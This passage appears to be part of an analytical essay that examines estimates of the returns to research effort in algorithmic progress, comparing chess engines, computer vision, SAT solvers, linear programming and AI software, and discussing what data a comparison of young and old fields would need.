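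The estimates are 0.39 for λ and 0.48 for β, with standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07. Doubling the number of tests would speed up progress by about 31%, and each doubling of efficiency would slow it by 28% if testing stayed the same. The resulting *r* is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15 and a range of roughly 0.5 to 1.1. The naive method gives 2.4, almost three times as much, because efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by only 23%.

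Unlike the US data, these give some evidence that effort mattered (*p* = 0.004). They also show diminishing returns after adjustment for changes in effort, which none of the speed records or rating lists could show. But the numbers depend on how Erdil and colleagues converted Elo into efficiency. On the advice of a major Stockfish contributor, they used a formula that equates a doubling of efficiency with about 99 points. If a doubling adds only 60 points, as people on chess forums used to assume, the same data give an *r* of about 1.4. And if each doubling adds fewer points as engines get stronger, a fixed conversion makes later progress look slower than it was, so part of the measured decline may come from the rating scale.

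Counting tests also leaves out some of the effort, including hours of thinking and the earlier work by shogi programmers that led to Stockfish's neural network in 2020. The statistical model allows for sudden jumps but treats the one from the neural network as luck, so the fit can't show whether the network opened up a new set of improvements. Volunteers may also run more tests when the ideas look promising, in which case progress would partly cause effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to correct for this and didn't find one.

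### Four fields of different ages

Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of progress for each of four other fields. They measured effort by counting the authors publishing on the subject. The doubling times below for the number of authors follow from the ratios of growth rates that Erdil and colleagues report.

| Field | Period | Doubling time, efficiency | Doubling time, authors | *r* | 90% interval |
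|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (sample efficiency) | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

The table allows a rough comparison of fields by age, though Erdil and colleagues didn't set out to make one. Efficiency doubled about eight times as fast in computer vision, where deep learning was new, as in linear programming, which was already fifty years old. The number of authors doubled about nine times as fast. On these figures, growth in research effort accounts for essentially all of the difference in speed, and the young field had no clear advantage in returns. SAT solving, one of the older fields, has the highest estimate of *r*.

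This evidence is suggestive at best. The intervals overlap, and a single rate per field can't separate λ from β. Erdil and colleagues had to start from assumptions about plausible values, which they set using the naive ratio, so it isn't surprising that their estimates came out near it. They also derived the SAT rate indirectly, by combining Moore's law with a finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

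The author counts also make it harder to compare fields of different ages. For computer vision, a new field, Erdil and colleagues used a narrow measure, counting only papers that also concerned deep learning. If they had counted everyone in computer vision, effort would almost certainly have grown more slowly and *r* would have been higher. They used broader categories for reinforcement learning and the two older fields, so a consistent choice might have given computer vision an advantage after all.

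A field may not have a single value of *r*. In linear programming, Bixby measured a 3,300x speedup between 1988 and 2004, after Karmarkar's interior-point method arrived. With *r* at 1.1, that speedup would have required cumulative effort to grow more than a thousandfold in 16 years, in a field that was already four decades old. Even at the top of the interval for *r*, effort would have had to grow about 14-fold. The new method, or the competition it started, probably raised the returns to effort for a while. If so, neither a value measured after 1998 nor the age of the field is a good guide to *r* in the years just before, and the field's age is no better a guide to *r* after 1998.

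### AI software and the compute left out

Eth and Davidson argue that *r* is probably above 1 for AI software, and they cite the same computer-vision estimate, 1.4 with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. They add that preliminary, unpublished work at Epoch AI gives an equal or higher value for language models. Their figures therefore don't independently support those of Erdil and colleagues. They acknowledge that the average quality of researchers may have changed as the field grew, and that a different count of researchers might have been more suitable.

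At an *r* of 1.4, each doubling of efficiency takes about 1.6 times as much work as the last. At 2.4, the optimistic end of the range, each doubling still takes a third more work than the last, so ideas are getting harder to find even there.

The biggest omission from a count of researchers is the computing they use for experiments. They now have far more of it, and counting only people credits them with all of the resulting progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, collects some of the missing figures. Staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. The paper also cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

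As a rough calculation, suppose efficiency triples each year, staff doubles and experimental compute grows 3.3-fold. Counting only staff, *r* is 1.6. If salaries are a third of research spending and compute is the rest, weighting the two growth rates by cost lowers *r* to 1.1. The one-third share is a guess based on the cost of developing individual models, because the companies don't publish their total research spending.

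Eth and Davidson respond to the possibility of a compute bottleneck by noting that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. That may well keep progress going if the supply of chips stops growing, but it doesn't correct an estimate of past returns that left out compute. We also don't know how well researchers and compute can replace each other. The economists cite an inconclusive attempt to measure this from changes in their relative prices.

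Their own estimate of *r* for language models is 1, which assumes that efficiency and research effort, including compute, both triple each year. With the same growth in effort, a 10x yearly gain in efficiency would give an *r* of 2.1, and a 1.5x gain would give 0.4. Both rates appear among the published estimates they list, so the uncertainty about efficiency makes *r* uncertain too. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration very loose and a first draft.

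This estimate also can't show a slowdown, because it divides growth rates, which assumes steady progress. Cunningham and his co-authors leave measuring returns when progress isn't steady to future work. Research effort has also become harder to measure since the period the estimate covers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI models had grown 100-fold in six months. A count of staff and experiments would leave out that work, making *r* look higher than it was.

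### What a comparison by age would need

None of these studies tests whether *r* is higher in young domains than in old ones. If *r* does not depend on age, doubling cumulative effort should produce the same efficiency gain in a domain's second year as in its twentieth.

The NanoGPT speedrun comes closest to having effort data from the start. The Decoder reports that METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% speedup, most of it spent on ideas that failed. METR calls the figure very uncertain, and because it is an average, it doesn't show whether early gains took less work.

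Each 1% gain almost certainly took more work as time went on. If every 1% had taken 16 hours, the first 20 records would have required about 4,400 hours in under eight months, and the next 57 only about 1,200 hours in 14 months. Work per month would have fallen by some 85% while the number of listed contributors rose from 9 to 36 and records came more often. Calculating *r* would require knowing the hours spent on each record, though, and those hours would leave out other people's published work, which produced many of the early gains.

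A proper comparison needs domains chosen without regard to how fast they improved. For each domain, it needs measurements of efficiency at a fixed level of performance on at least four dates, since the model has three unknowns, and more to allow for noise. It also needs a record of research effort from the beginning, including hours, experimental compute and failed attempts, and some account of the ideas that came from elsewhere. The rule for whom to count has to be the same for young and old fields.

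Effort must also vary for reasons other than progress. When people join because a field is doing well, and effort and progress rise together, no amount of data will separate the two exponents. A sudden budget cut or a company closing a project would help, because these need not result from the state of the research. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest a more direct method, in which AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. That would be expensive. It would be cheaper to use AI systems as the labour, and cheapest to ask managers how much more progress they would expect with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.
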